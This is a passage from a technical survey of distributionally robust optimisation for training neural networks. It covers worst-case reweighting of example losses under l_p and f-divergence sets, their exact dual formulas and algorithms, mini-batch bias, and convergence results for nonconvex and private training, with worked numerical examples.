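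For other exponents above 1, the change in weight $v_i$ has the sign of $\ell_i - a$ and is proportional to $|\ell_i - a|^{1/(p-1)}$. The changes must sum to zero, which determines $a$, and Kumar and colleagues find it by binary search between the lowest and highest losses. For $p = 1.5$, the exponent $1/(p-1)$ is 2. At the midpoint $a = 2.5$, the loss of 5 contributes $2.5^2 = 6.25$ and the others contribute $-(2.5^2 + 1.5^2 + 0.5^2) = -8.75$. The total is negative, so $a$ is too high. At 1.25 the total is positive, so $a$ lies between 1.25 and 2.5. Further halving gives $a \approx 2.32$ and a robust loss of 2.32.

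Kumar and colleagues timed these calculations inside value iteration, an algorithm for decision processes that repeats them for every state and action. With 100 states and 20 actions, the formulas for $p = 1$, 2 and ∞ made one iteration take about 1.5 times as long as in ordinary value iteration, and binary search at $p = 5$ made it take about 4 times as long. Solving the $p = 1$ case with a general linear programming routine took over 16,000 times as long.

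The robust loss rises with $p$ in the table, but only because all three rows have the same $r$. If the likelihood ratios have the same radius instead, the order reverses. The penalty is then

$$\rho\,\min_a \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n |\ell_i - a|^{p^*}\Big)^{1/p^*},$$

and $\rho = 0.1$ gives robust losses of 2.25, 2.19 and 2.15 for $p = 1$, 2 and ∞. It therefore makes no sense to say that one exponent is more cautious than another without saying which radius is held fixed.

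### The standard deviation as a penalty

At $p = 2$ the formula becomes the mean loss plus $\rho$ times the standard deviation. Robust training then penalises variation in the loss across examples, which is known as variance regularisation.

The hospital example shows how this affects the choice between two models. Model A has a mean loss of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.57, and model B has 0.42 and 0.06. The smallest l_2 ball that includes the later mix of images has $\rho = 4/3$. The robust losses are then 1.05 for A and 0.50 for B, which equal the models' average losses on the later mix. They match exactly because each model has only two distinct losses, one per hospital, so the worst reweighting can only change the hospitals' shares.

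Duchi and colleagues show that the standard deviation also appears for many other divergences when the radius is small. Suppose that $f$ is smooth near 1, with second derivative 2 there, and that the set limits the f-divergence to $\tau/n$. The robust loss is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i + \sqrt{\frac{\tau}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)} + \text{error},$$

where the error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the parameters range over a closed, bounded set and the loss doesn't change too steeply with them, the error is small for all parameters at once, so the approximation remains valid during training. After rescaling, it covers the Cressie–Read divergences of every order.

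The result doesn't cover l_p balls around a ratio of one with $p \ne 2$. These balls correspond to $f(t) = |t-1|^p$, whose second derivative at 1 is zero for $p > 2$ and infinite for $1 < p < 2$. However small such a ball is, its penalty is still the deviation in the dual norm rather than a standard deviation.

Duchi and colleagues point out that when the loss is convex in the parameters, the worst case over valid probabilities is also convex, but the variance generally is not. The robust loss therefore avoids a drawback of adding the standard deviation directly to the mean. The two objectives differ when the formula produces negative weights.

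### Restoring non-negativity

At $p = 2$ the formula gives example $i$ the likelihood ratio $1 + \rho(\ell_i - \bar\ell)/s$, where $\bar\ell$ is the mean loss and $s$ the standard deviation. The lowest loss gets a negative weight once $\rho$ exceeds $s/(\bar\ell - \min_i \ell_i)$. For the losses 0, 1, 2 and 5, this threshold is $\rho = 0.94$, or $r = 0.47$. With $r = 0.6$ the weights are −0.07, 0.09, 0.25 and 0.73.

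At $p = 1$, all the removed weight comes from the example with the lowest loss, so with 1,000 examples the formula already fails once $r$ exceeds 0.002.

A negative weight does more harm than a small numerical error because it rewards the model for doing worse. In the example with $r = 0.6$, the formula gives a robust loss of 4.245. Raising the loss of 0 to 0.5, with the others unchanged, lowers the result to 4.220. Gradient descent on this objective would push the network to increase its loss on the data point it fits best.

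Clavier and colleagues give an exact replacement. Their result concerns the lowest expected value of the next state, but the proof uses only the fact that there are finitely many states, so it applies equally to training examples. For values $V$ and valid weights $w$ in the ball, it states

$$\min_{w}\sum_i w_i V_i = \max_{\mu \ge 0}\Big\{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (V_i - \mu_i) - r\min_a\|V - \mu - a\mathbf{1}\|_{p^*}\Big\}.$$

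Setting $V = -\ell$ and changing signs turns this into the robust loss:

$$\max_{w}\sum_i w_i \ell_i = \min_{\mu \ge 0}\Big\{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\ell_i + \mu_i) + r\min_a\|\ell + \mu - a\mathbf{1}\|_{p^*}\Big\}.$$

The right-hand side applies the earlier formula to losses that may be raised but not lowered. It is at least as large as the worst-case weighted sum, because raising losses cannot reduce a sum with nonnegative weights, and the formula is an upper bound for the raised losses. Clavier and colleagues prove through Lagrangian duality that the best choice of $\mu$ makes the two equal. Only examples that end up with zero weight need their losses raised, and when the nominal weights are equal, those losses can all be raised to the same value.

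For $r = 0.6$ the results are as follows.

| $p$ | Simple formula | Floor for the losses | Exact robust loss | Exact weights on the losses 0, 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.500 | 1 | 3.450 | 0, 0.20, 0.25, 0.55 |
| 2 | 4.245 | 0.80 | 4.215 | 0, 0.04, 0.21, 0.75 |
| ∞ | 5.600 | 2 | 4.550 | 0, 0, 0.15, 0.85 |

At $p = 2$, raising one loss from 0 to 0.80 increases the mean from 2 to 2.20 but reduces the penalty from 2.245 to 2.015, so the total falls by 0.03. The error is much larger at $p = \infty$, where the simple formula gives 5.6, although no average of the four losses can exceed 5.

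Clavier and colleagues find the $n$ numbers $\mu_i$ by searching over only two, the constant $a$ and a scale parameter, which together determine the floor. They also need the exact version for value iteration, which applies the worst-case formula repeatedly. With valid probabilities, the error shrinks by a fixed factor each time, whatever the radius, but with negative weights this is guaranteed only for small radii.

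### A threshold on the losses

For the other kind of ball, $\|L\|_{L^p(P)} \le c$, the exact answer needs only one unknown number. Let $(t)_+$ denote $\max(t, 0)$, and pick any threshold $\eta$. For every likelihood ratio $L$ in the ball,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[L\ell] = \eta + \mathbb{E}_P[L(\ell - \eta)] \le \eta + \mathbb{E}_P[L(\ell-\eta)_+] \le \eta + c\,\big(\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^{p^*}]\big)^{1/p^*}.$$

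The equality holds because $L$ has mean one. The first inequality uses $L \ge 0$, so this derivation includes non-negativity from the start. The second is Hölder's. For $p > 1$, minimising over $\eta$ removes the remaining gap:

$$\max_{L}\,\mathbb{E}_P[L\ell] = \inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + c\,\big(\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^{p^*}]\big)^{1/p^*}\Big\}.$$

Both inequalities become equalities when $L$ is proportional to $(\ell - \eta)_+^{p^*-1}$ and has norm $c$. Examples with losses below $\eta$ then get no weight, and the others get more weight the further their losses are above $\eta$. If $c is large enough for all the weight to go to the highest loss, the best $\eta$ is that loss.

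For the four examples, the l_2 ball of weights with $r = 0.6$ is the ball with $c = \sqrt{2.44} \approx 1.56$. Its threshold is $\eta = 0.80$, which is also the floor in the table above. The losses of 1, 2 and 5 exceed the threshold by 0.20, 1.20 and 4.20, and dividing these excesses by their sum gives the weights 0.04, 0.21 and 0.75. With $r = 0.1$ the threshold is −7.35, well below every loss, so every example keeps some weight and the standard deviation formula is exact.

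The exponent controls how steeply the weight rises once the loss exceeds the threshold. With $\eta = 1$, the losses of 2 and 5 exceed the threshold by 1 and 4. Their weights are in the ratio 1 to 1 at $p = \infty$, 1 to 2 at $p = 3$, 1 to 4 at $p = 2$ and 1 to 16 at $p = 1.5$. Balls with small $p$ therefore put most of the weight on the few highest losses.

At $p = \infty$ the formula becomes $\eta + c\,\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+]$, the standard formula for CVaR at level $1/c$. Krokhmal (2007) introduced the wider family of risk measures in *Higher moment coherent risk measures* to model risk-averse preferences in optimisation under uncertainty. *A Characterization of Law-Invariant and Coherent Risk Measures through Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the same one-variable formula for exponents strictly between 1 and infinity. Its $p$ is the exponent on the losses, written $p^*$ here.

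A risk measure is coherent if it satisfies four conditions: higher losses never reduce the risk, adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the risk, doubling the losses doubles the risk, and the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks. Kuhn and colleagues recount the theorem that, under a mild continuity condition, coherent risk measures are exactly the worst-case expectations over sets of distributions. The mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation can violate the first condition, as in the earlier example, where raising a loss from 0 to 0.5 reduced the result.

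The meaning of the constant $c$ depends on the exponent $p$. The ball includes weightings that put all the weight evenly on a fraction of the examples as small as $c^{-p^*}$. With $c = 20$, this fraction is 5% at $p = \infty$ but only 0.25% at $p = 2$. Mo and colleagues used $c = 20$ and $p = 2$ to learn treatment rules.

The balls around a ratio of one fit a more general duality result, which Duchi and colleagues take from Ben-Tal and co-authors. For an f-divergence ball of radius $\tau$, the robust loss equals

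$$\inf_{\lambda \ge 0,\;\eta}\Big\{\eta + \lambda\tau + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\}, \qquad f^*(s) = \sup_{t \ge 0}\{st - f(t)\}.$$

Setting $f(t) = |t-1|^p$ and $\tau = \rho^p$ gives the exact robust loss for the centred ball, with two unknowns, $\lambda$ and $\eta$. In the Cressie–Read case, $f$ is a power of $t$ apart from linear terms, so $\lambda$ can be minimised out analytically, leaving only $\eta$. Neither formula contains the unknown weights, so training can update $\eta$, and $\lambda$ where it remains, by stochastic gradients alongside the network's parameters.

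### Computing the weights

Sorting the losses is enough to find the worst-case weights when $p = 1$ or $p = \infty$. *Projections onto the canonical simplex with additional linear inequalities* (Adam and Mácha, 2019) gives algorithms for both cases.

At $p = 1$, the algorithm makes the transfer already described for total variation. It moves a weight of $r/2$ from the lowest losses to the highest, or less if that would raise a weight above one. Starting with the lowest loss, it reduces each weight to zero before taking from the next. For $r = 0.6$, the loss of 5 gains 0.3, of which 0.25 comes from the loss of 0 and 0.05 from the loss of 1.

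At $p = \infty$ no weight may change by more than $r$. The algorithm adds as much weight to the example with the highest loss as this limit allows, takes the same amount from the examples with the lowest losses, and moves on to the second-highest loss. It stops when the examples gaining weight meet those losing it in the sorted order. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix moves weight towards the lowest values, so using it for a worst-case loss requires reversing the sort. Both algorithms take time proportional to $n\log n$ because of the sorting.

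The $p = 2$ case needs a numerical search as well. The exact weights have the form

$$w_i = \max\Big(\frac{1}{n} + t\,\ell_i - \kappa,\; 0\Big)$$

for some step size $t > 0$ and constant $\kappa$. This is the projection of the vector with entries $1/n + t\ell_i$ onto the simplex, the set of all valid weights. In other words, one moves from the nominal weights in the direction of the losses and then returns to the nearest valid weights. The search works as follows:

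1. Check whether the ball allows all the weight to go to the highest loss. For four examples with a single highest loss this requires $r \ge 0.87$. If so, the robust loss is simply the highest loss.
2. Otherwise, choose a step size $t$ and compute $y_i = 1/n + t\ell_i$.
3. Sort the $y_i$ from highest to lowest. Find the largest $K$ for which the $K$-th value exceeds $\kappa = (y_{(1)} + \dots + y_{(K)} - 1)/K$. Subtract $\kappa$ from every $y_i$ and replace negative results with zero.
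4. Measure the l_2 distance from these weights to the nominal ones. Increase $t$ if it is below $r$, decrease $t$ if it is above, and repeat.

A step size of $t = 0.1$ gives the weights 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.55, at a distance of 0.37. A step size of 0.2 gives 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8, at a distance of 0.66. The distance equals $r = 0.6$ at $t \approx 0.179$.

Adam and Mácha search over $1/t$ and prove that both bisection and Newton's method converge from suitable starting points. Each trial takes time proportional to $n$ with a projection algorithm that avoids a full sort, though their own code sorts for simplicity. In tests with 1,000 to 1,000,000 randomly generated losses, the number of trials stayed roughly constant. Their fitted curves imply running times for a million losses of about 0.2 seconds at $p = 1$, 0.8 at $p = 2$ and 0.5 at $p = \infty$. An earlier $l_2$ algorithm, whose worst-case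 running time is quadratic in $n$, needed about 1.7 seconds for 10,000 losses, compared with 0.006 for the new one. For a large network, computing a million losses will usually take far longer than finding their worst-case weights.

With equal nominal weights there is a simpler search, since the l_2 ball is also a chi-squared ball. Adam and Mácha reduce that problem to a single equation, which in terms of the threshold is

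$$\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^2] = c^2\,\big(\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+]\big)^2.$$

The ratio of the two expectations, $\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]$ over $(\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+])^2$, increases with $\eta$, so bisection finds the solution without any projection. In the example with $c^2 = 2.44$, the ratio is 1.88 at $\eta = 0$ and 2.72 at $\eta = 1$, so the threshold lies between 0 and 1. Once the search has located $\eta$ between two neighbouring losses, the condition is a quadratic equation, which one can solve exactly. For a general exponent above 1 and a ball around zero, the corresponding condition is

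$$\big(\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^{p^*}]\big)^{1/p} = c\,\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^{p^*-1}].$$

The projection method can also find how far the weights must move before the expected loss reaches a given level. Adam and Mácha note that swapping the objective and the constraint turns the worst-case problem into this one. Both problems' solutions lie on the same path of projected weights, and only the stopping rule differs. For the four losses, the expected loss first reaches 3 at an l_2 distance of 0.27, with weights of 0.11, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.46.

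Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Fast projection onto the intersection of simplex and singly linear constraint*, developed a faster search for this reverse problem. The search repeatedly multiplies the step size by a constant factor until the expected loss passes its target. It then repeatedly draws a straight line between two points on the curve of expected loss against step size, and tries the step size at which the line meets the target. Safeguards keep the search interval shrinking when the curve bends sharply. In their experiments, the search was faster than both the commercial solver Gurobi and a version of Newton's method for functions with kinks.

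## Training a nonconvex model when the set reweights examples

The worst-case weights depend on the losses, and every update of the network changes the losses, so training has to find new weights at each step. With all the data and an l_2 ball of weights, one step goes as follows:

1. Run the network on every example and record the losses.
2. Find the worst-case weights for these losses.
3. Compute the gradient of each example's loss, and average the gradients using the worst-case weights.
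4. Move the parameters a short distance against this weighted gradient.

For losses of 0, 1, 2 and 5 and a radius of $r = 0.6$, the weights are 0, 0.04, 0.21 and 0.75. Suppose the network has a single parameter and the four gradients are 1, 1, 1 and −2. Their plain average is 0.25, so ordinary training lowers the parameter. The weighted average is −1.25, so robust training raises it, which reduces the loss of 5 and increases the other three.

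The third step treats the weights as constants, although they depend on the parameters. This still gives the correct gradient if only one choice of weights attains the maximum. A small change in the parameters shifts the best weights, but near a maximum this shift has only a second-order effect on the weighted sum.

### Why mini-batches give a biased gradient

With a million examples, each of these steps requires computing a million losses. Ordinary training avoids this by using a small random batch, whose gradient equals the full gradient on average. That equality fails in robust training, because weight can move only among the examples in the batch.

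For the same four losses, CVaR at level 1/2 averages the worst half, so the robust loss is 3.5, the average of 2 and 5. If we draw batches at random with replacement, their robust losses average 2.0 for batches of one, 3.0 for batches of two and 3.2 for batches of four. A batch of one has nothing to reweight, so training on such batches is ordinary training.

The bias is always downwards because the robust loss is the minimum, over the threshold $\eta$, of an average over the data. Each batch has its own best threshold, and the average of the batch minima cannot exceed the minimum of the average.

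Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, bounded this bias for losses between 0 and $B$ and batches of $n$ examples. Up to constant factors, their bounds are:

| Robust loss | Bound on the bias |
|---|---|
| CVaR at level $\alpha$ | $B/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ |
| l_2 ball of likelihood ratios with radius $\rho$ | $B\sqrt{(1+\rho^2)\log n / n}$ |
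| Chi-squared penalty with coefficient $\lambda$ | $B^2/(\lambda n)$ |

They also prove a bound of order $1/n$ for any f-divergence set, provided the sorted losses have no large gaps. Since $|t-1|^p$ is a valid choice of $f$, this bound covers the l_p balls of likelihood ratios around one.

For Cressie–Read balls of order $1 < p < 2$, Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that the bias is at most of order $n^{-1/p^*}$. Halving this bound takes a batch 8 times as large at $p = 1.5$ and 2,048 times as large at $p = 1.1$. When $p$ is small, most of the weight falls on a few very high losses, which a small batch usually misses.

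Levy and colleagues also studied a multilevel estimator, which estimates the robust gradient of a large batch with a fraction of the computation. It first computes the robust gradient on a small batch of $n_0$ examples. It then draws a random level $J$, where each level is half as likely as the one before, and takes a batch of $2^J n_0$ examples. It subtracts the average of the robust gradients on this batch's two halves from the robust gradient on the whole batch, divides the difference by the probability of drawing that level, and adds the result to the small-batch gradient.

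On average, the corrections add up to the difference between the small-batch estimate and the largest-batch estimate. In the example with four losses, the correction averages 1.0 from one to two examples and 0.2 from two to four, which raises the estimate from 2.0 to 3.2. With $n_0 = 10$ and a largest batch of 10,240, the estimator uses only 110 examples on average.

For convex losses, the method gets within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum CVaR using on the order of $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. This number does not depend on the size of the dataset, and Levy and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can do substantially better in the worst case.

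Simple batches worked best in practice. Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, using ImageNet and a mixture of 60,000 handwritten and 600 typed digits. Training with batches of 50 to 5,000 examples took 9 to 36 times less computation than training on the full dataset. With a chi-squared penalty on ImageNet, batches of 5,000 came within 2% of the best training loss in 16.5 minutes, compared with 380 minutes for full-data training. The multilevel method did not get that close during the experiment because its gradients were too noisy. Batches of 10 were large enough on ImageNet but not on the digits.

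Robust training reduced the loss on the worst group of digits by 17.5 to 27% compared with ordinary training. On ImageNet it raised accuracy on the ten worst classes by about 4 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by about 1 point.

Levy and colleagues note that their algorithms run unchanged on neural networks and that their bias bounds hold without convexity. Their convergence guarantees, however, require it. The bias bounds also cover only the value of the loss, and two functions with similar values can have very different gradients. For example, $0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from zero by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. A stationary point of the batch objective therefore may not be nearly stationary for the full robust loss.

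### A penalty on distance or a fixed radius

So far the uncertainty set has had a fixed radius. Much of the work on neural networks instead subtracts a charge for distance from the nominal distribution:

$$\max_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \lambda D(Q, P)\big\}.$$

Here $D$ is a divergence and $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of divergence. The first version is the constrained problem and this one is the penalised problem.

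The two behave differently as training proceeds. Let $D$ be half the chi-squared divergence, and let $\lambda$ be large enough to keep every weight positive. The worst likelihood ratios are then $L_i = 1 + (\ell_i - \bar\ell)/\lambda$, and the penalised loss is

$$\bar\ell + \frac{s^2}{2\lambda},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the mean loss and $s$ the standard deviation. The worst distribution lies at a distance of $\rho = s/\lambda$, which depends on the current losses. A constrained problem would add $\rho s$ to the mean, with $\rho$ fixed in advance.

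With $\lambda = 4$, the losses 0, 1, 2 and 5 have likelihood ratios of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.75, and the distance is 0.47. If training halves all four losses, the distance also halves. Penalised training therefore moves towards ordinary training as the network fits the data. In the constrained problem, halving every loss leaves the worst-case weights unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues prefer the constrained problem because its solution minimises the worst-case loss over a stated set, whereas a penalty gives no such guarantee for a radius chosen beforehand. Levy and colleagues point out that users rarely know the right radius, so it often makes sense to tune the penalty weight $\lambda$ directly on validation data.

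The constrained problem is also harder to solve. Its dual includes $\lambda$ as an unknown and divides by it, so the gradients can become very large as $\lambda$ approaches zero. $\lambda$ approaches zero when the ball is large enough to allow all the weight to go on the highest loss. Levy and colleagues report that Namkoong and Duchi tried stochastic training directly on this dual in 2016 and found that it did not converge. They also show that, for every batch size $n$, some constrained chi-squared problem has batch gradients whose variance stays above a fixed level. For CVaR and the chi-squared penalty, the variance falls in proportion to $1/n$.

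### Training the threshold with the network

Making the threshold $\eta$ a trainable parameter removes the batch bias. For the penalised problem, the joint objective is

$$J(\theta, \eta) = \eta + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\ell(\theta; Z)-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big].$$

Write $L_\eta$ for the derivative of $f^*$ at $(\ell-\eta)/\lambda$. The two gradients are

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_P[L_\eta \nabla_\theta \ell], \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_P[L_\eta].$$

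The weights $L_\eta$ average one only at the best threshold, where they are the worst-case likelihood ratio. Both gradients are averages over the data, so a random batch gives unbiased estimates of them. Each training step computes the losses on a batch, turns them into weights using the current $\eta$, and updates both $\theta$ and $\eta$. With half the chi-squared divergence, the weight is $\max(0, 1 + (\ell - \eta)/\lambda)$.

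The drawback is that $\eta$ can lag behind the losses as the network changes. For the four losses and $\lambda = 4$, the best threshold is 2. If $\eta$ is $-18$ instead, the weights become 5.5, 5.75, 6 and 6.75, which average 6 rather than 1. This makes the gradient in $\theta$ several times too large, so a step size that was safe before may be far too large. The same weights result if one bad step raises every loss by 20 while $\eta$ stays at 2.

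Jin, Zhang and colleagues analysed this problem in *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021). (Jikai Jin, the first author, is not the Jin whose work on saddle points appears in the background section.) Standard theory for stochastic gradient descent assumes that the gradient changes at a bounded rate and that its noise has bounded variance. Their counterexample is a loss close to $x^2$ with slight noise, which meets both assumptions. With a chi-squared penalty, $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 0$, the joint objective grows like $x^4/4$ and violates both. Its gradient changes at a rate of about 300 at $x = 10$ and about 30,000 at $x = 100$, and the variance of the stochastic gradient grows in proportion to $x^2$.

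The lagging threshold causes this problem. Suppose each example's loss changes at a rate of at most $G$ as the parameters move, and its gradient at a rate of at most $\beta$. Exact chi-squared weights, recomputed at every step, sum to one and shift at a rate of at most $G/\lambda$ in the l_1 norm, so the gradient of the penalised robust loss changes at a rate of at most $\beta + G^2/\lambda$. Levy and colleagues state this bound for convex losses, but the reasoning also applies to nonconvex ones. However, computing exact weights requires either the whole dataset or a biased batch.

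### Normalised steps

Jin and colleagues show that, after rescaling $\eta$, the gradient of $J$ changes at a rate of at most $K_0 + K_1\|\nabla J\|$, where $K_0$ and $K_1$ are constants. This property, called generalised smoothness, means that the gradient can change quickly only where it is already large. The noise variance has a similar bound, which grows with the squared gradient norm.

Generalised smoothness favours steps of fixed length. Suppose that $K_0 = K_1 = 1$ and the gradient norm is 100. Ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves the parameters by 10. The first-order decrease in the objective is $0.1 \times 100^2 = 1{,}000$, but the curvature term can be as large as $\tfrac12 \times 101 \times 10^2 = 5{,}050$, so the objective may rise. A step of length 0.1 in the same direction has a first-order decrease of 10 and a curvature term of at most about 0.5.

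A fixed length creates a different difficulty, because the step is just as long when the gradient estimate is mostly noise. Jin and colleagues can guarantee progress only if the error is less than half the gradient norm. They therefore average the gradients of recent batches, which is called momentum, and then divide by the length of the average:

$$m_t = b\,m_{t-1} + (1-b)\,g_t, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \gamma\,\frac{m_t}{\|m_t\|}.$$

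Here $w$ combines $\theta$ and the rescaled $\eta$, $g_t$ is the batch gradient, $b$ is the momentum factor and $\gamma$ the step length.

This algorithm finds a point where the expected gradient norm of the robust loss is at most $\varepsilon$, using on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ gradient evaluations. Ordinary smooth nonconvex training has the same rate, and no stochastic gradient method can improve on it without further assumptions. Halving $\varepsilon$ makes the bound 16 times as large. The bound also grows like $\lambda^{-3}$ when $\lambda$ is small, so strong robustness can require many more gradient evaluations.

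The proof assumes that the same constants $G$ and $\beta$ hold for all parameter values and that the variance of the loss across examples is bounded, though the losses can be unbounded. The toy network from the background section, with loss $(1-w_1w_2)^2$, violates these assumptions because its gradient grows without limit as the weights grow. Networks of rectified linear units also have kinks. The theorem can therefore describe such networks only approximately, in a region where the parameters stay bounded and the kinks have little effect.

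Another assumption is that the derivative of $f^*$, which turns losses into weights, changes at a bounded rate. For a Cressie–Read divergence of order $p$, this rate is $(1+(p-1)u)^{(2-p)/(p-1)}$ at $u = (\ell - \eta)/\lambda$ when the weight is positive.

| $p$ | Rate at which the weight changes with $u$ | Where the rate is bounded |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1 + u/2$ | Only if losses are bounded |
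| 2 | 1 | Everywhere |
| 3 | $1/\sqrt{1+2u}$ | Only if no weight approaches zero |

Unless the losses are bounded, the theorem covers only $p = 2$ among the Cressie–Read orders above 1. For $p = 2$, it applies directly to a penalty on the squared $l_2$ distance of the ratios from one.

Jin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, with a chi-squared penalty and $\lambda = 0.1$. One task was to predict age from more than 160,000 photographs of faces, two thirds of which showed people aged 18 to 30. Normalised momentum converged after 25 epochs (passes through the data), while stochastic gradient descent with ordinary momentum had not converged after 100.

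The other task was CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, cut to between 1,425 and 4,985 training images per class. On dogs, the class with the fewest images, test accuracy was 44.8% with ordinary momentum and 49.8% with normalised momentum. The average over all ten classes rose from 70.6% to 73.5%. Both networks minimised the same robust objective, so the gain comes from the optimiser and doesn't measure the benefit of robust training.

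### Constrained Cressie–Read sets

The 2024 algorithm of Zhang and colleagues extends the theory to a fixed radius for orders $1 < p \le 2$. Its proof requires bounded losses and fixed constants $G$ and $\beta$.

Keeping the constraint and adding a small penalty with coefficient $\lambda_0$ stops $\lambda$ from reaching zero. In the new problem, $\lambda$ is always at least $\lambda_0$, and the problem's value differs from the original by at most $2\lambda_0\tau$, where $\tau$ is the divergence radius. A smaller $\lambda_0$ makes the approximation more accurate but the objective less smooth.

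The algorithm alternates between an ordinary stochastic gradient step on the network parameters $\theta$ and a Frank–Wolfe step on the pair $(\lambda, \eta)$, which must stay inside a rectangle. The Frank–Wolfe step moves the pair part of the way towards the corner where the linear approximation of the objective is lowest, so the pair never has to be projected back into the rectangle. At the end, the gradient in $\theta$ has an expected norm of at most $\varepsilon$, and the pair is within $\varepsilon$ of its best value for the current network.

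The guarantee is much weaker than the one for the penalised problem. The number of steps is of order $\varepsilon^{-(p^*+3)}$ and the batch size for the second update is of order $\varepsilon^{-(2p^*+2)}$, so the total number of samples is of order $\varepsilon^{-(3p^*+5)}$. This is $\varepsilon^{-11}$ at $p = 2$ and $\varepsilon^{-14}$ at $p = 1.5$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the total by 2,048 and 16,384 respectively. The exponent grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1.

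Zhang and colleagues trained AlexNet, an older image network, at $p = 2$ on the same imbalanced version of CIFAR-10. They used batches of 128, far smaller than the theory requires. The three classes with the lowest accuracy were cats, deer and dogs.

| Class | Training images | Ordinary training | Constrained | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 2,965 | 54.0% | 55.0% | 52.7% |
| Deer | 1,950 | 51.5% | 58.7% | 55.8% |
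| Dogs | 1,425 | 47.1% | 49.4% | 49.5% |
| Average over all ten classes | | 72.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |

The paper attributes the low accuracies to the small number of images, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because cars had only 2,715 training images, fewer than cats, and ordinary training classified 86% of them correctly. A reweighting method gives more weight to examples with high losses, whatever the cause of those losses.

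For l_p balls around a likelihood ratio of one, the theorem applies directly only at $p = 2$. For $1 < p < 2$, training on the larger Cressie–Read ball finds a stationary point of an upper bound on the l_p robust loss, but this point may not be stationary for the l_p robust loss itself.

### Separating the network from the threshold

The ICLR 2025 paper by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Large-Scale Non-Convex Distributionally Robust Optimization*, returns to the penalised problem and finds a simpler structure. With $\eta$ fixed, the gradient in $\theta$ changes at a rate of at most

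$$\beta\Big(1 + \Big|\frac{\partial J}{\partial\eta}\Big|\Big) + \frac{G^2M}{\lambda},$$

where $M$ bounds the rate at which the weights change with $u$. The average weight is $1 - \partial J/\partial\eta$, so this formula makes the earlier example precise. The objective is irregular in $\theta$ only when the average weight is far above one. In $\eta$ it is smooth in the ordinary sense, with a rate of at most $M/\lambda$, so gradient steps on $\eta$ can correct the average.

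The algorithm in the 2025 paper therefore updates $\eta$ first and then the network, with a cap on the length of the network's step, and needs no momentum. With the full dataset, even plain alternating gradient descent with fixed step sizes reaches a stationary point in order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps. The stochastic version takes order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps with batches of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$, so it uses order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples in total, the same as normalised momentum.

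Variance reduction lowers the total to order $\varepsilon^{-3}$. The method, called SPIDER, computes an accurate gradient on a large batch every $q$ steps. In between, it uses a small batch to estimate only how much the gradient has changed since the previous step:

$$v_t = v_{t-1} + \nabla J_{\text{batch}}(w_t) - \nabla J_{\text{batch}}(w_{t-1}).$$

Both gradients use the same examples at two nearby points, so most of the noise cancels in their difference. The total computation is of order $\varepsilon^{-4}/q + \varepsilon^{-2}q$, which is smallest when $q$ is about $1/\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the total falls from the order of $10^8$ to $10^6$, ignoring constants. This saving requires a stronger condition, that each example's gradient changes slowly between nearby points.

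*Variance-reduced Clipping for Non-convex Optimization* (2023) had already established a complexity of order $\varepsilon^{-3}$, with high probability, for general functions with generalised smoothness. Zhang and colleagues prove their bound for the expected gradient norm, using a shorter argument specific to robust training. *Trust Region Methods For Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization Beyond Lipschitz Smoothness* (2023) gives a method with complexity of order $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ for reaching a second-order stationary point, where the gradient is small and the loss has no direction of strong downward curvature. This condition excludes many saddle points but not poor local minima.

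The experiments in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 paper are small. One predicts life expectancy from 34 features, using a linear model and 2,000 training examples. Both new algorithms lowered the robust objective faster than normalised momentum. The other experiment trains a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 features from a pretrained ResNet-50. The basic algorithm did about as well as normalised momentum, and the variance-reduced one was faster. In both experiments, an earlier normalised version of SPIDER did about as well as the new variance-reduced algorithm. The experiments give little evidence about training a whole network, because their nonconvexity comes from a penalty on the model's weights.

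### Training with differential privacy

A training method that gives some examples large weights may reveal more about them. Differential privacy limits this risk by requiring that changing one record barely changes the distribution of the trained model. With a privacy budget $\kappa$, such a change can raise the probability of any outcome from $p$ to at most $e^\kappa p + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small constant, so a smaller $\kappa$ gives stronger privacy.

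Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Private Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization under Distributional Uncertainty*, make the alternating SPIDER method private. Their algorithm clips the batch gradients and the differences between them, and adds Gaussian noise to each. The joint objective suits private training because, for a given $\eta$, each record affects only its own term in the average. If the method used explicit worst-case weights, changing one record could alter every other record's weight.

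For $n$ training examples and $d$ parameters, the expected gradient norm at the end is at most of order

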